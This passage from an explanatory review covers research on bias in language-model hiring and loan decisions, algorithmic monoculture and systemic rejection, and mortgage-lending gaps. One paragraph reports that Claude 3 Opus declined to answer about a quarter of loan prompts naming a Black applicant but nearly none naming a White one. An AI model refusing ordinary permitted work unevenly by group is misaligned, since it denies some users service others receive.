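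The researchers compared ten pairs of base and post-trained models. Post-training raised the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%. These percentages are high partly because the gaps in the base models were very small. By the paper's figures, the advantage rose from under 3% to about 13% for women and from about 2% to 10% for Black applicants. The disadvantage for disabled applicants grew from about 3% to 8%.

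But base models follow instructions poorly, and they hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training made the effect of each qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The effects of being a woman or Black became about five times as large, so they grew only somewhat more than the effects of relevant qualifications. The effect of disability became about 2.5 times as large, so it shrank relative to the effects of qualifications. Much of the apparent amplification may reflect models getting better at using everything in the CV.

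*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found weaker support for overcorrection. It also compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, but signalled race and sex through names. Post-training increased the selection of Black and female applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average, and more consistently reduced the selection of older applicants. Two models accounted for nearly all of the change for race. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 selected Black applicants 7.1 points less often than White ones, and post-training reduced that gap to 0.2 points without overcorrecting. IBM's Granite 4 went from selecting Black applicants 6.5 points less often than White ones to selecting them 1.0 point more often.

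The results may differ partly because stating an applicant's race or sex activates what the model learned about discrimination more strongly than a name does. This would fit the dialect experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models produced positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt mentioned race but harsh descriptions of speakers of African American English. *Aligning to What?* (2025) similarly found that preference training left most of the hidden dialect associations in a small Mistral model unchanged and shifted those in Llama 3 only a little.

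Gao and colleagues' figures offer little support for their further claim that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, as one would expect if the same training caused both biases. The correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across all 13 models, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women but had no significant racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap and only a modest one for sex.

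The results on disability suggest a more specific version of the explanation, that models overcorrect for the groups developers train them to treat fairly. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined 110,295 safety-related examples from Olmo 3's public training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, sex in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, those about disability were 34% less common than those about sex and 40% less common than those about race. This fits the pattern of hiring decisions, but the three groups also differ in many other ways. For instance, a model may have learned from its training text that employers expect disabled workers to cost more.

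These models penalized disabled applicants less than human employers did in earlier field experiments, where applicants who disclosed a disability received 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is loose, because the models had to choose one of two applicants, while an employer can ignore both.

Researchers could test the overcorrection explanation with a controlled experiment. They would post-train copies of one base model on the same data, except that one copy would get no examples about race and sex, and another would get as many examples about disability as about race. If the explanation is right, the first copy should show little preference for women or Black applicants, and the second should treat disabled applicants better. Olmo's open data and published copies from each stage of training would make this possible. The test should include both names and stated identities. It should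 also use realistic job applications, since Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write their CVs, which creates a bias unrelated to names. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common, and had seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, write new versions. They then asked models to choose between a version they had written and another version of the same CV, while controlling for content quality.

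Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions of the CVs to the human ones. The measured bias was 67% to 82% for the major models, and highest for GPT-4o. Preferences were less consistent when models compared their own CVs with those by other models. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to those by Llama 3.3 and, less strongly, to those by GPT-4o, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own.

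In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. An accountant with a Nigerian qualification who applies to a firm in Leeds might therefore miss the shortlist because she wrote her own CV, even if the model assessed her qualification correctly.

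Xu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to models recognising their own style. They cite earlier research which found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. A general preference for fluent, familiar prose could have a similar effect, and would explain why models favoured their own writing over human writing much more consistently than over other models' writing. Quality is also hard to control for completely, because a rewrite is partly meant to improve the writing.

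The advantage depends on how many applicants use the tools. If every applicant used the employer's model, nobody would gain from it, but their CVs would be harder to tell apart. The bias will hurt any group whose members use these tools less.

### Can the models tell a strong application from a weak one?

A screener that treats all groups equally may still be bad at screening. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether four recent models detected when a CV lacked something the job required. They used 14 job descriptions from India and, for each, a basic CV that met every requirement. They removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones, which produced 210 CVs in total. Each model assessed every CV 20 times.

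Yes-or-no decisions often stayed the same when the CV changed. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 without three of the required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three desirable extras. But when the researchers asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted all three versions every time. A bias audit that uses only yes-or-no decisions could therefore find no gap even if the model scores one group lower.

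Scores revealed more differences, but the same score did not mean the same thing in every model. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 65 would therefore usually mean "yes" from the first two models and "no" from the others. An employer that changed models and kept the old cut-off could reject many people it would previously have interviewed.

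The researchers also asked the models to check the CVs against a list of qualifications. The resulting checklists can be wrong, even though they may look more rigorous than a single score. All four models reliably noticed the desirable extras, but when the researchers removed three required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

When the models compared CVs directly, the order of the CVs affected the result. All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs in one prompt, the best one did best when it came last. An employer could reduce this effect by running each comparison in both orders, at twice the cost.

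Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting between CVs with surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection against discrimination, and CVs with other Indian surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one version of a surgeon's CV 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari, though other cases went in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so they are better evidence of how erratic a model can be than of caste bias.

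In hiring, a score is valid if applicants who score higher go on to do the job better. Noticing a missing qualification is only a minimum test of that, and none of these audits followed people into a job. Even the "stronger" CVs were just designed to be stronger. GPT-5.6 wrote the basic ones, and 15 experts who reviewed the variants agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average.

None of the audits described here included the latest models from the three leading American developers, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The audit of 14 models used mostly small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Employers with many applicants may well choose such models, but they may also buy a finished product whose vendor has added its own prompts, cut-offs and filters. Results for an earlier model are a poor substitute for testing the product itself, because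 models from the same developer have differed in the size and direction of their bias.

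## Does a shared model reject the same people everywhere?

Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all four. If the employers decide independently, 6.25% of applicants (0.5⁴) get four rejections. If all four use the same model with the same cut-off, 50% get four rejections. The other half get four acceptances, so sharing a model leaves the average number of rejections unchanged but concentrates them on the same people.

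Employers that decide independently will also tend to reject the same people, because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, everyone applies to four employers, and each employer independently rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 80% of the weak ones. Each employer then rejects half of all applicants, but 41% of the weak applicants and 0.2% of the strong ones are rejected by all four, which is 20.6% of all applicants. A high rate of *systemic rejection*, in which every employer a person applies to turns them down, therefore does not by itself show that employers share a model or a mistake.

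### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

A shared algorithm can harm employers as well as applicants, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank applicants with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

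Here is an invented example with three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. The table shows the chances of hiring the outstanding applicant:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% | 44% | 88% |
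| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 uses recruiters | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Switching from recruiters to the algorithm raises a firm's chance from 44% to 50.5% if the other firm uses recruiters, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if the other firm uses the algorithm. So both firms adopt it, and each one's chance falls from the original 44% to 42.5%.

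This happens because separate rankings give the outstanding applicant a second chance. If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss this person whenever it ranks them last, which is 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm misses this person 40% of the time. When it does, the second firm's recruiters choose this person from the remaining two applicants 70% of the time, so both firms miss them only 12% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

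Their theorem needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm before it has a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect, though a much more accurate one may not. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time and last 10% of the time, one of the firms would hire them 90% of the time, which is better than with recruiters.

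The loss also has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the total value of the people hired under the best possible arrangement is at most twice the total when each firm acts in its own interest. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use recruiters, which yields only 1.07 times the total value reached when both use the algorithm.

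The proof starts from the total value of the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement. When firms act in their own interest, other firms may hire some of these people before the intended firm's turn. If the people hired early are worth at least half of the total, the firms together have secured at least half of the best possible value. Otherwise, people worth more than half are still available when their intended firms choose, and those firms could get at least that value by switching to the ranking methods they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

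Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but a market that loses half the possible value is hardly working well. The guarantee also assumes that each ranking method is at least as likely to put any two applicants in the right order as in the wrong one. For biased rankings, the limit rises to

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

where δ measures how far a method can fall short of that standard. If the right order can be only 80% as likely as the wrong one for some pairs, δ is 0.2 and the limit is about 2.6. If it can be only half as likely, the limit is 5. A model that undervalues Nigerian accounting qualifications would have this kind of bias. And because the calculation counts only the value of the people hired, it gives no measure of the harm to those who are left out.

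*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies larger markets in which applicants can choose between offers. It finds that a shared algorithm selects weaker applicants, makes applicants better off overall, and reduces the advantage of sending more applications. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains why. With separate algorithms, an applicant needs only one firm to score them highly, and if there are many firms, the best applicants almost always find one. With a shared algorithm, anyone who gets one offer gets them all and can take the job they like most.

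When firms share an algorithm, the number of applications a person sends matters less, because applying to ten firms yields only one independent assessment. This helps people who lack the time or money to apply widely. How much employers gain from using separate algorithms also depends on the kind of mistakes the algorithms make. If they occasionally make enormous errors, an applicant's highest score may reflect luck more than ability, and in the extreme case firms would do no better than hiring at random.

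### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence from real applicants comes from pymetrics, whose hiring software is not generative. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications made by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score at least 0.5.

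Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so independent decisions at that rate would have rejected about 3% of the first group everywhere (0.418⁴) and 0.02% of the second. Bommasani and colleagues use a more precise baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate and assumes that a different, randomly chosen person applied to each position. The share of people rejected everywhere was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications. In a simulation described below, the baseline was under 0.1% at ten applications.

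The 4% figure for ten applications represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

The rejections were linked partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so playing badly once affects every application they make through pymetrics in that period. Some companies also shared a model, but very few people applied to two companies with the same one, so most of the excess must come from different models responding to the same game results in similar ways.

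Bommasani and colleagues believe that this excess may be specific to hiring through a single vendor. For comparison, they used the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large American companies. The systemic rejection rate in that experiment was close to the rate expected if decisions were independent. For four applications, it was 28.9%, against an expected 33.3%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants had similar qualifications by design, so few were weak enough for every employer to reject. Real applicants vary, so even independent employers will all reject some of the same people, as the example of strong and weak applicants showed. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits their finding. The pymetrics data therefore show that rejections were correlated, but not how many were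 mistakes.

To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers calculated how 495 of the vendor's models would have judged 939 randomly chosen applicants. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited the analysis to models that shared an applicant with a model that had actually judged the person, an average of 145 models per person. If people applied at random among these, they would need 25 applications to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

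The models did not reject anyone for every job, but some people had to apply much more widely to be recommended. That is harder for someone who can work in only one town or occupation. Even a recommendation meant only that a recruiter might look at the application.

### A fair average can hide unfair jobs

A shared vendor can also put the same group at a disadvantage at many employers. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. But US guidelines apply the test to each job. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of the 772 they could test for Black applicants (10.62%) failed.

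The reason is that positions with small gaps, or with gaps in the other direction, dilute the large ones. Here is an invented example with 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each of two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 120 | 102 | 0.85 |

The vendor passes overall but clearly fails on the first job. The overall pass does not help Black applicants for that job, who may not want the second one.

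The positions that failed for Black applicants received about 26% of their applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions failed, and these received about 15% of their applications. If both groups had been recommended for the failing positions at the same rate as the most successful group, Black applicants would have received about 11,500 more recommendations and Asian applicants about 29,300 more.

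These figures already allow for some positions failing by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. The true number of affected applicants is probably higher than the study could show, because most people did not state their race. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model and its games do not ask about race.

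### Do different language models reject the same people?

Employers that buy language models from different companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match only a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

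Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between them. But models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two models could choose the same one without having learned it from the same source. Jo and colleagues' work on question difficulty raises a similar problem.

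Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. They compared the models' ratings for some of the pairs with a human rating and treated any difference as an error. Errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But if the human rating was wrong, models that were right would appear to share an error, which could make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

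The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms each chose one of the language models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 75% if all the firms had used one model, and about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if their decisions had been independent. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

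A second simulation gave each of 30 firms one job to fill from 60 applicants, so half the applicants went without a job whatever the firms did. The results matched Peng and Garg's predictions. Of the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model was the least likely to place the applicants with the highest human ratings, but successful applicants got jobs they liked more. People who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as people who sent one when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when decisions were random and independent.

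Firms in this study hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models. These models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. They included Claude Sonnet from October 2024 and GPT-4o mini, so the tradeoff between accuracy and variety may be different now.

### How much of the agreement is good judgement?

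Post-training makes models agree more about whom to reject. Bone and colleagues had ten base models and their post-trained versions choose between two applicants for a job in one of 76 occupations. They varied the name and graduation year of one applicant to signal race, sex and age, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted that applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

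The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models 17.3%. If the models had decided independently and been equally likely to favour either applicant, the figure would have been about 1%. If all ten had always agreed, it would have been about 50%.

Most of the increase was unrelated to race, sex or age. Bone and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the eight versions of an applicant, so that only the rest of the profile could affect the average. The correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.377 after post-training. The correlation between how the two models' choices changed with race, sex and age rose by only 0.092.

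Post-trained models also responded more to qualifications. How well an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Race, sex and age explained about 1.5% in both. This suggests that models agree more with each other partly because they have become better at recognising suitable applicants.

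The extra agreement may not all reflect good judgement. Bone and colleagues measured the match by how similar the profile's wording was to the vacancy's, not by how well anyone did the job. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it could come from shared quirks, such as underrating the same foreign degrees.

The differences between groups are easier to interpret, because the versions of each applicant had the same qualifications. For the post-trained models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age. Age mattered most, with exclusion averaging 20.1% for older applicants (45 and over) and 14.5% for younger ones (35 and under). Post-training lowered the selection rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and lowered it in eight of the ten models.

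Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made inequality between the groups worse, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. Exclusion rates among base models ranged only from 2.9% to 8.3%, so the gap in percentage points was small, but the most excluded group was almost three times as likely to be excluded as the least excluded one. After post-training, it was less than twice as likely.

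The overall rates also depend heavily on the task. An applicant who loses to one strong rival in this test might beat the rivals at another firm, so 17.3% is not an estimate of how many people would be rejected everywhere. When models instead rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion ranged from 47% to 55% across groups for post-trained models and stayed below 1% for base models. Older applicants again did worse. All the models were small enough to run on a single chip, and the profiles were much shorter than real CVs.

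Bone and colleagues could examine post-training stage by stage in only one model family, Olmo 3. The bias against older applicants roughly doubled during the stage in which the model learned to imitate example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in recognising qualifications, so a developer that skipped it to avoid the bias would lose much of the improvement too.

### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

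Hedden and Raghavan argue that the most common objection to monoculture, that it shuts more people out of work, is mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms use the same ranking, because one firm's second choice can still be hired by another. In the example of the four employers, each employer accepts everyone who passes, so the number of jobs isn't fixed. More people then get work when the employers decide independently, but only because there are more jobs.

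Hedden and Raghavan also reject the claim that a shared algorithm must leave the same people out year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. If the firms shared an algorithm and it reversed its ranking, the person left out the first year would get a job the next.

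A group is not necessarily safer with many algorithms either. If we know nothing about the algorithms, any given set of people is equally likely to be left without jobs whether one algorithm ranks everyone or many do. If we know that every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is more dangerous, because separate algorithms might put different groups at the bottom. But if we know that none of them has such an extreme bias, a shared algorithm can't leave out a whole group, while separate algorithms together still could.

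Hedden and Raghavan consider two other objections stronger. One is that separate algorithms collectively use more information, as in the models of Kleinberg and Raghavan and of Peng and Garg. The other is that if a shared algorithm underrates a type of applicant, firms may never discover the error, because they don't hire such people and so never learn how well they would have done. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information made better choices over time than firms that all started with the same equally limited information.

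Hedden and Raghavan propose combining many algorithms into one that uses all their information. In their simulations, this combined algorithm led to better hires than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. They admit that it may be impractical, since someone would still have to collect all the information the separate firms use. Combining models also cannot remove a mistake they all make. For example, if ten models underrate a Nigerian qualification, their average will underrate it too.

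If firms fill the same number of jobs whether or not they share a vendor, as the argument about a fixed number of jobs assumes, then the 4% in the pymetrics data is not an estimate of how many people a shared vendor leaves unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this assumption can fail if many firms pursue the same few candidates and some jobs go unfilled.

Even when the number of people out of work stays the same, it matters who is out of work and for how long. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found long unemployment reduces a person's chances of getting an interview. Ten people who each miss one year of work may therefore suffer less lasting harm than one person who misses ten. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm will respond to new experience and qualifications. That helps someone who can improve a weak CV, but it is less help to the accountant in Leeds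 if the model misjudges her degree, because she can't change where she earned it or get the experience that might make up for it.

Evidence from Bone and colleagues suggests that many language models put older applicants at a disadvantage, so employers buying from different developers may not protect them. Bone and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between employers. An applicant could avoid much of that discrimination by applying elsewhere, which would be harder if every employer's software had the same bias.

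Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, makes a different objection. As Hedden and Raghavan describe it, she argues that people deserve a chance of having a human consider their application, and that anyone a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would spread that chance more widely. She favours adding some randomness to the screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that human consideration is usually of little value to someone who doesn't get the job. They add that people who fail the screening did have a chance before they applied, as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the title when the season began.

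The comparison with sport works only if the screening measures the right thing. A team that loses has been beaten at the game itself, while an applicant may be rejected because software misread her CV. A human reader might notice the mistake. How much that would help depends on what share of the people rejected everywhere were rejected by mistake, and none of these studies measured that.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs is less convincing when decision-makers apply a fixed standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But a bank that considers an applicant too risky can make fewer loans instead of lending the money to someone else. If every bank used the same model and cut-off, more people could end up without a loan.

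## What happens when language models assess loan applications?

Lenders do not normally let a language model decide who gets a loan, so the evidence on how these models would decide comes from experiments. Most of it concerns American mortgages, because US lenders must report the applications they receive to the government, along with their reasons for refusing.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) describe how lenders usually assess mortgage applications in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* A loan officer or a website first checks the applicant's credit score and stated income, and may discourage people who look unlikely to qualify. The applicant then submits a formal application with payslips, tax returns and bank statements. The lender enters the details into an automated underwriting system, which recommends for or against the loan. Most of these systems apply the rules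 of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, or of government agencies that insure mortgages. The systems cannot use race or neighbourhood. The loan officer does not make the final decision, and a lender can refuse someone the system would accept.

A lender could use a language model to sort an applicant's documents, help an underwriter assess the file or draft the explanation of a refusal. It is unclear how many lenders do this. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the advisory firm STRATMOR in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside suppliers' tools for classifying documents, underwriting and scoring risk. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just language models. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann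 (2026) write that language models usually predict default from tables of figures less well than established models do. They see more promise in using language models to extract information from documents for a conventional credit model.

### How unequal is mortgage lending already?

In 2023, US lenders refused conventional home-purchase loans (those without government insurance or a guarantee) to 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. These figures come from the *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance. Lenders refused Black applicants almost three times as often as non-Hispanic White applicants, but the impact ratio for Black applicants was about 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule.

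The CFPB warns that these rates don't account for every legitimate difference in risk. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) analysed over 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024. It controlled for the lender and the applicant's finances, and found that Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely than White applicants to be turned down. But the public records it used leave out credit scores.

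Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records that included credit scores and the underwriting systems' recommendations. They found an unexplained gap of about 2 points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. They believe even this overstates unequal treatment by lenders, because they could not see some risk factors, such as savings. The lenders that were least strict with White applicants had almost no unexplained gap. A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points.

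So most of the gap in refusals reflects differences in what lenders know about applicants, including credit scores that averaged more than 40 points lower for Black applicants than for White ones. These differences would justify that part of the gap only if the scores were equally reliable for everyone.

### Too little on file

Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, on a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't. In *How Costly is Noise?*, they tested the score on the credit records of 50 million Americans. For people who had been refused a mortgage, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

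The main cause they identify is that these applicants have fewer loans, fewer kinds of loan or a shorter history on file. One old mistake then has too much influence. Blattner told Stanford HAI that a single default several years ago may be of little use in predicting the future, but a person with one credit card has little else on record to balance it.

A simple calculation shows how this can cost a good borrower a loan. Suppose creditworthiness averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a person's score is their true creditworthiness plus random noise with standard deviation s. If both follow a normal distribution, the lender's best estimate is

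estimate = score / (1 + s²)

Two applicants can both have a true creditworthiness of 1 and a score of 1 but receive different estimates. If the first has a full record and an s of 0.5, the estimate is 0.80. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, so if the second is a minority applicant, s would be 1.1 and the estimate 0.45. A lender that requires 0.6 will accept the first and refuse the second. Noise also makes some bad risks look better than they are, so the lender approves some bad loans as well as refusing good ones.

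This under-representation differs from a shortage of Yoruba web pages because the credit model may have plenty of examples from the group but too few facts about each person. Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group, or giving a small group more weight, barely narrowed the difference in accuracy. Differences in what the credit files contained explained about half of that difference. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for each group cut the gap in approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whose earlier refusals were mistakes, judged by the more precise scores.

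Better algorithms alone may therefore do little for people with short records. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgages. They give two reasons why a better model might affect groups differently. It can fit more complicated patterns, and it can infer a characteristic such as race from the other data. Bhutta and colleagues cite this research as evidence that better prediction could slightly reduce gaps in refusals, while Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version as a warning that machine learning could lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

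A language model might help if it found useful facts that credit scores leave out, such as regular rent payments in a bank statement. The audits below did not test this, because they gave models only a short list of figures on which to base a decision.

### When the prompt states the applicant's race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining one of three credit scores with one of two races, Black or White. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge.

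The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants and set their interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would reduce the chance of approval by the same amount. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap to 0.47 percentage points.

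Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also set higher interest rates for Black applicants. The racial gap in approvals varied more between models. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, which left little room for a gap. Claude 3 Opus approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than White applicants. It also gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the prompts that described the applicant as Black, but answered nearly all of those that described the applicant as White.

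Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect them to use general-purpose models as underwriters. When the researchers signalled race through names instead, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap to 10 basis points. When only the city differed, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not significant.

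Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five publicly downloadable models on 197 simulated applicants whose finances resembled those of real borrowers. The table shows how many basis points more the models charged Black applicants on average. For the last column, the prompt named a university instead of a race: Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black.

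| Model | Credit score and race | Full finances and race | Full finances and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 | +16 |
| Mistral 7B | +20 | +14 | +1 |
| Command R | −97 | +23 | +12 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 | +12 |

When given full finances and a stated race, four of the five models showed a larger racial gap in interest rates than the 6.5 basis points that Cook and Kazinnik cite for human lenders after similar controls. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Command R charged Black applicants almost one percentage point less when it had only a credit score, and more when it had the other figures. With more information, four of the models changed the rate based on race for fewer applicants. For Mistral, the share fell from 51% to 23%. An applicant's university is an imperfect signal of race, since nearly all Brigham Young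 students are Mormon and a model may respond to that.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Tripathy and Buckmann later tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B showed no gap either.

### One application, two neighbourhoods

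Agarwal and colleagues left out applicants' race and name and changed the neighbourhood in each application. They started with real applications for conventional home-purchase loans that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had refused in 2023. All came from census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

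For each application, they looked for a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and found one for 8,373 applications. The models then assessed each of these applications twice, once with its original tract and once with the matched one. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and the two prompts differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents who belonged to a minority.

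The four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it adapted for finance (Llama-Open-Finance-8B), Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report.

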